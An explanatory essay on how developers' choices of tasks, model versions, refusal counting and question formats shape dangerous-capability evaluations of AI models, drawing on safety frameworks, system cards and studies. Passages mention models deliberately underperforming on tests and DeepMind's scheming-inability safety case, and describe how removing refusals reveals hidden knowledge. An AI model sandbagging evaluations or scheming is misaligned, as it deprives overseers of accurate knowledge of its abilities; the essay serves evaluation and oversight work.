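# How a developer's choice of tests can hide dangerous AI capabilities

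## What a capability test is meant to show, and who designs it

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as guiding a beginner through making a biological weapon, breaking into a defended computer network, or taking over the work of AI researchers. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release. Companies and governments rely partly on the results in decisions about releasing a model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the field by a large international group of experts.

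A model's abilities emerge as it trains on enormous amounts of data, rather than being built in one at a time, so developers have to test it afterwards to find out which abilities it has. The tests sometimes miss one, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify*, a paper on the assumptions behind this kind of testing.

What happens after a test depends on the developer's safety framework. In this published policy, the developer sets thresholds, the levels of ability at which it will treat a model as dangerous, and states what it will do when a model reaches one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since published their own, and the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, as Williams and Freund (2026) recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

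OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High model as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model as one that could open new routes. Under the *Preparedness Framework* itself, OpenAI does not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. Whether a model reaches a threshold can therefore make a large difference in time and money.

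The thresholds are defined in words rather than as test scores, so somebody has to decide which tests show whether a model has reached one. OpenAI restated its definition of the Critical threshold in cybersecurity in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). One way for a model to reach it is to find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them with no human help. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI's framework leaves out the details of the tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the company cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

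Outsiders mostly learn the results from a system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model to describe how the model was trained and tested. Anthropic now also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which assess the overall risk from its models and explain why the company went ahead. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of its scaling policy, have the final say on whether the assessment is adequate. Williams and Freund like the new reports but note that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

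### From a feared harm to a published claim

A chain of choices connects the harm that worries people to the sentence about it in the system card. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out most of such a chain for hacking. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. A developer could use this template to argue that a model is too weak to add much to cyber risk.

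The developer starts with a harm and narrows it to a particular attacker, method and target, because "hackers attack infrastructure" is too broad to test. Goemans and colleagues consider a person with some technical background but no security training, who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The fear is that the model could make this person as capable as a cybersecurity apprentice. They deliberately chose the easiest dangerous scenario, because a model that cannot help with it probably cannot help with harder ones.

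A developer can't test a model by letting it attack a real power grid, so it needs proxy tasks. The usual choice in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the solver has to get into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. Grading is easy because the solver either has the string or doesn't. Goemans and colleagues use one set of challenges for finding flaws and another for exploiting them.

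The developer also chooses the test conditions. It may test the version that customers will get, which might refuse to hack anything, or a version without the refusals. It decides how many attempts the model gets and which tools go with it, such as a web browser or a scaffold (software that gives a model tools and memory and lets it work in repeated steps). It chooses a rule for turning the attempts into a score. It also decides what score would count as dangerous, ideally after watching human beginners and apprentices try the same challenges.

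Suppose a test has 40 challenges. Beginners with an internet connection solve 5 and apprentices solve 16. Beginners working with the model, given basic tools and one attempt at each challenge, solve 13. The developer can truthfully report that the model did not lift beginners to the apprentice level, and the system card may then state that the model gives unskilled attackers no significant help. But three more solved challenges would have reversed the finding. Beginners might have solved three more, with no change in the model's underlying capabilities, if they had a second attempt at the 27 they failed, a better scaffold, a version of the model that refuses less often, or a different selection of challenges.

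### Why a failure proves less than a success

A model that captures a flag has shown that it can. If it fails, the evaluators have learned only that it fails with those prompts, those tools and that many tries. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but a failure sets no upper bound. The model might succeed at the same task with more training or a better scaffold, and evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have found everything it can do. They cite a benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the flaws of one common type. When other researchers gave the same model a new scaffold, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

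Successes also need careful interpretation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models can find shortcuts through multiple-choice questions, which inflates their scores. A model that does well on practice systems may also perform poorly in a real network. A success proves that the model can do the task, but whether that ability could lead to harm is still a matter of judgement.

A model's failure on a test is still some evidence that it lacks the ability. How strong that evidence is depends on how likely the test was to bring the ability out if the model had it. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has some ability, and the test comes back negative. If the test would have brought the ability out nine times in ten, the chance falls to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.70), or about 4%. If it would have done so only one time in five, the chance falls to 0.24 / (0.24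 + 0.70), or about 26%. Barnett and Thiergart hold that evaluations "do not provide strong evidence about the lack of capabilities". That seems right about weak tests and too strong about very thorough ones, but both kinds can produce the same score, and a reader of a system card often cannot tell which was used.

### The premise behind a rule-out claim

A developer who concludes from its tests that a model is below a threshold is making a rule-out claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls the reasoning behind such a claim an inability argument: the system poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The argument also assumes that if the evaluators could not get the model to do something, nobody else will either, though developers seldom write this assumption down.

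A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability depends on the model and on how the evaluators' skill, time and budget compare with those of everyone who will later get hold of it, some of whom will have tools that do not exist yet. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a state that could use its private database of software flaws to train the model on better material than the evaluators had.

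In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart break the premise into parts. The evaluators must have thought of every route to harm that matters. Success at the proxy task must be necessary for success at the real one, because otherwise a model could fail every practice challenge and still find another way into the power company. The evaluators must also have gotten the model to show its full ability, which is called elicitation.

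They think a developer could perhaps justify all this for misuse by people. Evaluators would have to be better than attackers at getting harmful work out of the model, and they can have advantages that attackers lack, such as access to a version without safety training or the ability to train the model further on the dangerous task. Evaluators lose this advantage if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it for download. For a model that acts on its own, they see no way to justify the premise at present, since the model might use abilities that no tester found or deliberately do badly on the test. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues called deliberate underperformance hypothetical. Researchers have since observed it in experiments, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists tests that would withstand it among its priorities.

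Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. They would also halt development where the justification falls short. Since they believe that many of the assumptions cannot be well justified today, this comes close to calling for a halt now, and most developers would reject it for that reason. But a regulator could require developers to disclose their assumptions and decide separately what should follow from a bad one.

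Goemans and colleagues show what such a list might look like. For each step of their argument, they state the assumption it depends on and the ways that assumption could fail. One of these is that evaluators may have an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly on. They also mark where they have no evidence, including for the assumption that they have found all the main reasons a test might understate a model's capabilities.

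Developers have been slow to put this into practice. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities it would need to scheme against its developers. The reviewers found that the company relied almost entirely on behavioural tests and gave no argument for why such tests were enough to support its conclusion.

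### Why developers mostly test their own models

A developer has the model months before anyone else does, has versions that nobody else will ever see, and decides whether outsiders get access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders can often only send the model text and read its replies, and they rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes how the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. But in July 2026, testers told Axios that their time with new models had in some cases shrunk from weeks to days (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily,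 so "you have to stay on their good side".

Cost is another reason. Long tests use a lot of computing power, and good test material can be expensive. The head of one testing company told Axios that building a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark would require buying unpublished software flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

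Some test material is also hazardous. To find out whether a model can help build a weapon, a tester may have to ask it to do part of the work, and publishing the questions and correct answers could help someone trying to build one. This is a fair reason for secrecy, and Anthropic lists public safety, along with protecting trade secrets, among its reasons for redacting Risk Reports. But secrecy also keeps outsiders from noticing that a test was too easy or too hard.

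### What pulls the results down, and what pulls them up

The strongest incentive to find a low result comes from the consequences of a high one. Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting of Anthropic's framework, described this incentive in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Under the old version, declaring that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down unilaterally. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's systems lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. He was also arguing for dropping the commitment that caused the pressure, which gave him a reason to emphasize that pressure. Still, such an admission is unusual from an employee, and Williams and Freund list the same incentive among the reasons for the change.

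Release schedules create the same incentive. A company that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival, and the easiest testing to cut is the slow work of finding out whether the model could have done better.

Caution can lead a developer to treat a model as dangerous before tests show that it is. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards against biological and chemical misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, by Karnofsky's account, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had yet to release, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules. Both companies accepted some disadvantage in making these decisions, which is evidence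 against the idea that developers always understate what their models can do. Publicity may also encourage developers to report dangerous abilities, because a company that calls its model dangerously good at hacking is also telling customers that the model is very good with software. OpenAI's announcement doesn't reveal whether publicity was a motive.

Tests can understate a model's capabilities without anyone intending to deceive. Goemans and colleagues propose that evaluators of the most serious risks keep improving their prompts and tools until the model no longer fails for silly reasons and further effort brings little improvement. A team with a launch date may stop sooner and sincerely believe the low score it gets. Anthropic reported a similar problem in October 2024, in its policy's update log (Anthropic, 2026). Some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the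 model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company judged the risk of a serious understatement to be low and began to track such gaps. It also lengthened the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, because the old deadline risked rushed work.

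## Choosing the tasks

If a developer's tasks leave out a kind of harm, the tests won't reveal whether the model can cause it, even with careful prompting and plenty of computing power.

### Harms that no task covers

Readers can find omissions by comparing the name of a risk with the tests listed under it. Developers often group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together as CBRN. The CBRN evaluations in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 concentrate on biological threats. They include virology tasks, questions about bioweapons, and an attempt to get past the screening that DNA-synthesis companies use.

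Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, announces only chemical and biological tests, but all of the automated ones concern biology. For chemical weapons, Anthropic relied on red teaming, in which people try to plan an attack with the model's help. Two chemistry experts judged the model about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0 out of 4. These three judgments are very little evidence. Anthropic already assumes that the model could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and applies safeguards accordingly. The lack of chemical evidence therefore matters most for Anthropic's further claim that the model cannot replace the rare experts who could develop a new weapon.

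Some omissions make a model look more dangerous than it is. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) looked at two obstacles that sceptics of AI-assisted bioweapons emphasize: acquiring the hands-on skill that comes only from laboratory work, and getting a well-equipped laboratory without anyone noticing. The tests that developers reported in 2025 barely covered either obstacle, so a model could pass all of them and still leave its user unable to make a bioweapon.

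### What eight developers tested

Ho and Berg went through what eight developers had published about biological risk by June 2025.

| Developer | Biological-risk tests in its latest report, June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4) | Ten: four automated tests, three uplift trials or red-teaming exercises, two with human graders, one of unclear form |
| OpenAI (o3 and o4-mini) | Four: two closed-question tests, one open-ended test with an automated grader, one with human graders |
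| Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Five: four closed-question tests, one open-ended test with human graders |
| Meta (Llama 4) | Said that it had run tests, with no details beyond a mention of red teaming |
| xAI | No results; a draft policy listed four tests that the company had considered |
| Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek | Nothing |

Benchmarks, which are sets of closed questions that software can grade, made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These lists are so short that one more test would have moved OpenAI's share by ten percentage points. It matters more that some developers reported several kinds of test and others reported none.

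Meta's report shows that Llama 4 was tested, but not which tests were run or how the model did on them, so it gives no reason to think the model either safer or more dangerous. The missing results matter more because Meta released Llama 4 for download and cannot recall it. A developer can also mislead readers without lying, by running ten tests and describing only the six with reassuring results. Ho and Berg's analysis gives no sign that any of the eight developers did this, but an outsider would have no way to notice.

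Anthropic now publishes each chemical and biological test with its result, and for the automated tests it usually gives the score it would consider notable. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and has since revised it, with dated notes on the changes. The table's other entries describe developers' practices as of June 2025, which may have changed.

Even a long report can omit details that readers need to interpret a test. For one biology benchmark, OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria in a reporting standard, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). Ho and Berg were puzzled by Anthropic's uplift trial for Claude Opus 4. People with only the internet scored 25%, and the threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold improvement, or 125%. The report did not state whether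 scores could exceed 100%, so readers could not tell whether the threshold could be reached.

### When every model passes

Ho and Berg found that three public benchmarks were used most. They thought many questions in the first, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), read like a science quiz. It consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. The second, LAB-Bench, covers general laboratory research. In one part, the model must spot artificial errors inserted into published laboratory protocols, although a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. Ho and Berg considered the third, the Virology Capabilities Test, much more informative. Its questions are about why a virology experiment went wrong, often come with images, and have answers that are hard to find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

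In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on the public biology benchmarks. By June 2025 they had clearly passed the experts on most of them and were approaching perfect scores, which made it hard to tell models apart. The exception among the three was the virology test, where the top score, from OpenAI's o3, was only 43.8%, about twice the experts' average. Anthropic had called this test saturated because its model beat the experts. Ho and Berg thought that was a mistake, since no model was close to a perfect score. For a rule-out claim, though, the experts' score matters more than a perfect one, because a developer can't argue that a model knows too little to be dangerous once it outscores the experts.

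Low scores on these benchmarks used to be good evidence of safety, because a model that fails a quiz about viruses is unlikely to guide anyone through making a virus. High scores are much harder to interpret. Ho and Berg concluded that the 2025 tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make bioweapons. But because the tests left the danger plausible, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Until recently, developers could rely on models doing worse than experts, but on most biology benchmarks they no longer can (METR, 2026).

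By September 2026 Anthropic had dropped the bioweapons questions and LAB-Bench from its list. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and it considers any score above 0.80 on them notable. It also reports a score of 0.58 on the virology test, which barely separates recent models. When Anthropic updated the software that runs that test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic now calls its automated biology tests "necessary but not sufficient" for judging models of this class.

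Anthropic has handled saturated tests differently across fields. In biology, it took the high scores as support for treating the model as possibly dangerous. In AI research, it stopped running its automated tests after models passed the best human scores, and it now relies mainly on its staff's experience of working with the model. A helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its danger thresholds on a test of running online influence campaigns. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the people the model tried to influence were simulated. Those objections are reasonable, but a low score would presumably have counted in the model's favour. Until Anthropic replaces the test, its results can only reduce the company's concern about the model.

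### When every model fails

A test can also be so hard that a model could become much more dangerous without reaching its threshold. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model designs DNA fragments that are meant to get past screening and then assemble into a dangerous virus. To reach even the "low concern" level, a model has to meet all five design criteria for all ten target viruses with at least one method. Mythos 5.1 met them for one virus. A model that met them for nine would still fall below the lowest level of concern, even though an attacker needs only one virus.

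The grading is also unreliable. It can reject designs that might work and pass designs that would never produce a working virus. Anthropic doubts that the results are a meaningful guide to whether the designs would work and intends to drop the test.

Human exercises can have the same problem. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had teams write research plans with the model's help and had graders rate them. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. No plan so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Yet 27 of the 32 participants across two scenarios said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. The graders estimated that reproducing the plans without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model is below the company's higher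 biological threshold, but asks what score would have put it above. He also doubts that this method will show in advance that a model is about to cross the threshold.

### How the form of the question moves the score

Developers like multiple-choice questions because software can grade them cheaply and consistently. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much this format affects scores. The experiment grew out of a larger study of scaffolds, in which one scaffold lowered average safety scores by 7.3 percentage points. That scaffold split each question into parts and usually lost the answer options in the process, so Gringras wanted to know how much the options themselves mattered.

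Five models answered 220 questions in two versions, one with answer options and one without. They answered each version once directly and once through a scaffold that collected three answers to the whole question and combined them. This gave 4,400 answers in total. On each benchmark below, a higher score is better.

| What the questions test | Number of questions | With options | Without options |
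|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting pressure to agree with the user | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Avoiding social bias | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| General knowledge | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% |

On the questions about resisting pressure, the top-scoring model depended on whether the questions included answer options. GPT-5.2 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% with options, but Claude led by 75.0% to 60.0% without them.

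Some of these gaps may come from the grading. Software compared the multiple-choice answers with a key, while another AI model judged the open answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the grading from the effect of the question format. A few questions also made little sense without their options. When Gringras removed three of these from the general-knowledge set, the gap for direct answers shrank from 8.8 to 6.0 points.

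The experiment did not test dangerous knowledge, and Gringras says it is unclear whether the effect would appear there or in which direction. The closest comparison is probably general knowledge, where every model did better with answer options. If the same is true of questions about weapons, multiple-choice tests make models look more dangerous than they are.

The virology test normally requires selecting every correct statement from a list, and Ho and Berg note that this is harder for models than writing an answer freely. The experts took the test in this form too, so a developer that changed the form but kept the experts' old average as the baseline would be comparing results from two different tests.

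### From single steps to a working virus

Making a weapon takes many steps, and most tests cover one at a time. Suppose a plan has six steps, and novices succeed at each one 50% of the time alone and 70% of the time with a model's help. A test of any one step would show a success rate 1.4 times higher with the model, which a developer might fairly call a modest improvement. If success at each step is independent of the others, the chance of completing the whole plan rises from 1.6% to 11.8%, more than sevenfold.

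Testing single steps can also exaggerate the danger. Suppose the model raises novices' success rate to 95% on each of the first five steps, but they still manage the sixth only 2% of the time. They then complete the plan about 1.5% of the time. A developer that tested only the first five steps would get alarming results, even though nearly all novices would fail to complete the plan.

Only a trial with real people and real equipment can settle which of these is closer to the truth. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest one so far, which the research organization Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind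 and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

Participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Staff told participants what to produce but not how, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

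Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, against five in the internet group (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

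A different choice of tasks would have changed the experiment's main finding. The researchers found no significant benefit over the whole core sequence. They would have reported one (79.7% against 62.5%) if they had tested only cell growing and counted only the people who attended nearly every session.

The core sequence was also too hard to reveal much. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%), so finding no difference is weak evidence that none exists. The pooled estimate is more useful because it makes a very large effect on a typical task unlikely, but the researchers devised that analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

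The trial weakens the case for treating high benchmark scores as a measure of danger. Its participants had access to o3, the model that scored twice as well as expert virologists on the virology test. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks overstate how much help a novice gets, because experts write the questions. A novice may not know what to ask or may not recognize a wrong answer. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos are better than text at showing how to handle cells.

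Models seem to help novices much more when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI outperformed experts as well as novices who had only the internet. The difference may arise because a model supplies most of the knowledge a novice lacks but little of the manual skill.

The laboratory trial may have understated the danger. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those in the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph of failing cells might have gotten them better advice. The models are also old now. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. On the other hand, the researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would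 have to obtain. The trial covered only novices, so it has little bearing on whether a model could help a team of experts design something new.

Trials like this are too slow to run before every release. According to METR, this one took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while participants were in the laboratory. Money is less of an obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers use in between. That could work for a model that stays on its developer's servers, where the developer can tighten the safeguards if a trial shows that the model is dangerous, but not for a model that people have already downloaded.

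### Questions to ask of a task list

A reader with only a system card can still ask:

- Which harms does the name of the risk cover, and which of them have no task?
- Do the tasks follow an attack from beginning to end? If they cover single steps, is the step most likely to stop an attacker among them?
- Who does the work in the test: the model alone, an expert using it, or a novice using it? Is that the person the developer's claim is about?
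- Did the human experts answer the same questions in the same form as the model?
- How did the last few models score? If they all did very well or very badly, could this test have detected a dangerous improvement?
- What result would have led the developer to the opposite conclusion, and did it say so before running the test?
- Which tests in the developer's previous report are missing from this one, and does it explain why?
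- Did the developer run any tests whose results it has not published?

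## Choosing the version of the model to test

Once a developer has chosen its tasks, it has to decide which version of the model to test on them. A model goes through several versions before customers can use it, and the developer can make others just for testing.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. The resulting raw model contains a lot of knowledge, but it tends to continue whatever text it receives instead of following the instructions in it. During post-training, the developer trains it to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools, and usually to refuse harmful requests. The released product often also has filters that block dangerous questions and answers.

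| Version | What it is | Why it might score low despite having the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pretrained model | Has learned from text, but not how to follow instructions | It doesn't do what the task asks |
| Model trained as an agent | Can follow instructions, use tools and work in steps | It may refuse, if its training included refusals |
| Helpful-only model | Lacks the training and filters that make a model refuse | The developer left some refusals in, or damaged the model while removing them |
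| Released product | What customers get, with refusals and filters | It refuses, or a filter blocks its answer |
| Model fine-tuned for the harmful task | Has had extra training on the dangerous work itself | The extra training was too short or of the wrong kind |

The right version depends on what the developer wants to claim. A developer that wants to show that customers can't get harmful help should test the released product. Showing that the model lacks a dangerous ability requires a version that will really attempt dangerous tasks, because users may find a way around the released product's refusals and a thief could take the model without its filters.

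### What training adds to a raw model

In 2024 METR measured how much post-training matters. It put together 195 tasks, including programming puzzles, repairs to broken servers, hard questions that required web searches, and two very easy hacking challenges. METR meant the tasks to test general skill as an agent, not dangerous abilities.

METR then ran successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on the tasks, all with the same simple scaffold. The raw model succeeded 5% of the time, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023, after post-training, succeeded 30% of the time. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent raised the success rate by about as much, so OpenAI's post-training improved performance roughly as much as a new generation of models did.

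METR next tried to improve the June version's performance. It improved the prompts and tools, and had the model propose eight actions at every step. A second model, trained on nearly 9,000 human ratings, picked the best one. The success rate rose to 38%. This rate and the previous one each had a margin of error of about six points, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

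A developer that tested only the raw model would have reported a success rate one-sixth that of a model already on the market. Part of this gap may exist because METR spent only a day or two finding good prompts for the raw model, but a developer in a hurry might spend no longer.

METR also tentatively concluded that it is hard to dramatically improve the performance of a model that has already been competently trained as an agent. This conclusion is weaker than the first because METR did not have full access to GPT-4, and OpenAI had probably trained it more for ordinary office and programming work than for dangerous tasks, where there may be more room for improvement. Even an eight-point gain could move a model past a threshold.

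Other results are mixed. GPT-4 Turbo's hacking score rose sharply with a new scaffold, which shows that a model can still have a lot of undiscovered ability after post-training. But when Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, gave extra hacking training to an OpenAI model that already had extensive training as an agent, its scores barely changed.

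### When a refusal counts as a failure

Suppose a test has 100 questions about making a weapon, and a model knows the answers to 70 of them. Its safety training makes it refuse 80 of the questions, whether or not it knows the answer. It answers the other 20 and gets 14 right. If the developer counts refusals as wrong answers, the model scores 14%. If human experts score 40%, the developer can report that the model scores far below them, even though a helpful-only version would have scored 70%.

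The developer could instead count only the questions the model answered, which gives 14 out of 20, or 70%. But this works only if the refusals are unrelated to how difficult the questions are. A model is likely to refuse the most dangerous questions most often, so its score on the questions it answers may be a poor estimate of how it would do on the rest. The developer can avoid this problem by testing a version that doesn't refuse.

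Wallace and colleagues studied gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI released for download in August 2025. They used one of OpenAI's own tests, which asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts score about 20% on it. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained away the refusals and gave the model more training in biology, it scored higher than the experts.

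The gap can be just as wide in cybersecurity. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. (OpenAI then built a newer version of the test, in case Astra had seen some of the material in training.) But the version that customers first got would not write even demonstration attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Anyone who tested only that version would probably have recorded a score near zero.

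Some tests provoke almost no refusals because their questions look harmless. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested ten downloadable models from Meta and Alibaba with and without their safeguards. On the biology part of the WMDP quiz, Meta's models scored from about 55% for the smallest to 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed these scores. But it raised the models' rate of compliance with open requests about biological weapons from typically less than 5% to as much as 95%.

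Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied knowledge by compliance to estimate how much dangerous help a model would give. Suppose that the smallest and largest models both comply with 4% of requests when they have safeguards and 95% when they don't. With safeguards, the estimates are about 2% for the small model and 3% for the large one. Without safeguards, they are 52% and 81%. A developer that tested only the versions with safeguards would conclude that the large model was hardly more dangerous than the small one.

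The multiplication is crude because a model that does well on harmless-looking questions may do worse on dangerous ones. Removing safeguards can also damage a model. With some methods, the quality of answers to ordinary trivia questions fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, so testing a carelessly made helpful-only version could understate the model's abilities.

Readers also have to check what a developer means by testing "without safeguards". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes some tests run without the filters and other protections around the model. Those tests measured how safely the model itself responds, so its trained refusals were still in place. Results from such a version help readers judge the refusals, but they can't show what the model could do if it didn't refuse.

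### Results before and after safeguards

In early 2025, few developers published enough for an outsider to tell whether a model lacked a dangerous ability or only refused to use it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) reviewed what six companies had reported. Only OpenAI, for its o1 model, gave detailed results both with and without safeguards. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models but did not define "low", and it gave no results for the versions with safeguards. Google reported results only for the version of Gemini 1.5 with safeguards.

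Meta published one sentence about weapons tests on Llama 3.1, and it was unclear which version had been tested. In a separate hacking study, Meta described some of its models as running "without guardrails", although they still refused some requests. Alibaba gave brief results for its protected models, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests at all. Outside evaluators also mostly tested protected versions, possibly because they couldn't get unprotected ones.

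Bowen and colleagues then ran their own tests on four commercial models. They had no access to helpful-only versions, so they estimated each model's knowledge with the about 400 chemistry questions in WMDP, which models rarely refuse. To measure willingness, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classified as unsafe.

OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70% to 75% on knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10% to 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but scored only 55% and 45% on knowledge. A test of willingness alone would have put o1 in the same group as Gemini, even though o1 would be considerably more useful to someone who got past its refusals.

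These results are more useful as an illustration than as a ranking. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a later summary, describes the dividing lines of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance as arbitrary. It also suggests that the Claude and Gemini models might be safe to release for download, but a chemistry quiz is far too little evidence for that.

Llama 3 allowed a more direct comparison, because anyone can download and retrain it. Bowen and colleagues made helpful-only versions of five Llama models and tested each model before and after the change.

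| Llama model | Knowledge score, original | Knowledge score, helpful-only | Refused dangerous requests, original | Refused dangerous requests, helpful-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 22% | 23% | 74% | 8% |
| 3.2, 3 billion | 28% | 29% | 84% | 3% |
| 3.1, 8 billion | 54% | 52% | 80% | 8% |
| 3.1, 70 billion | 64% | 64% | 46% | 8% |
| 3.3, 70 billion | 66% | 66% | 64% | 21% |

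Refusals fell steeply, and the knowledge scores stayed the same. But when the models had to answer the dangerous requests in their own words, the share of correct answers did not clearly rise once they stopped refusing, and for the two smallest models it fell. Bowen and colleagues had little confidence in these scores, partly because some models gave more correct answers than their refusal rates should have allowed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, but weaker evidence about how much useful help the model gives once it stops refusing.

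Developers have a good reason to publish results for both the helpful-only model and the released version, though a claim to have ruled out a dangerous capability depends on the helpful-only results. One objection to requiring both is that a developer needs only one convincing argument for safety. If the helpful-only model can't do anything dangerous, it hardly matters whether the released version refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that the released version's results show whether the safeguards will be ready for the next, more capable model.

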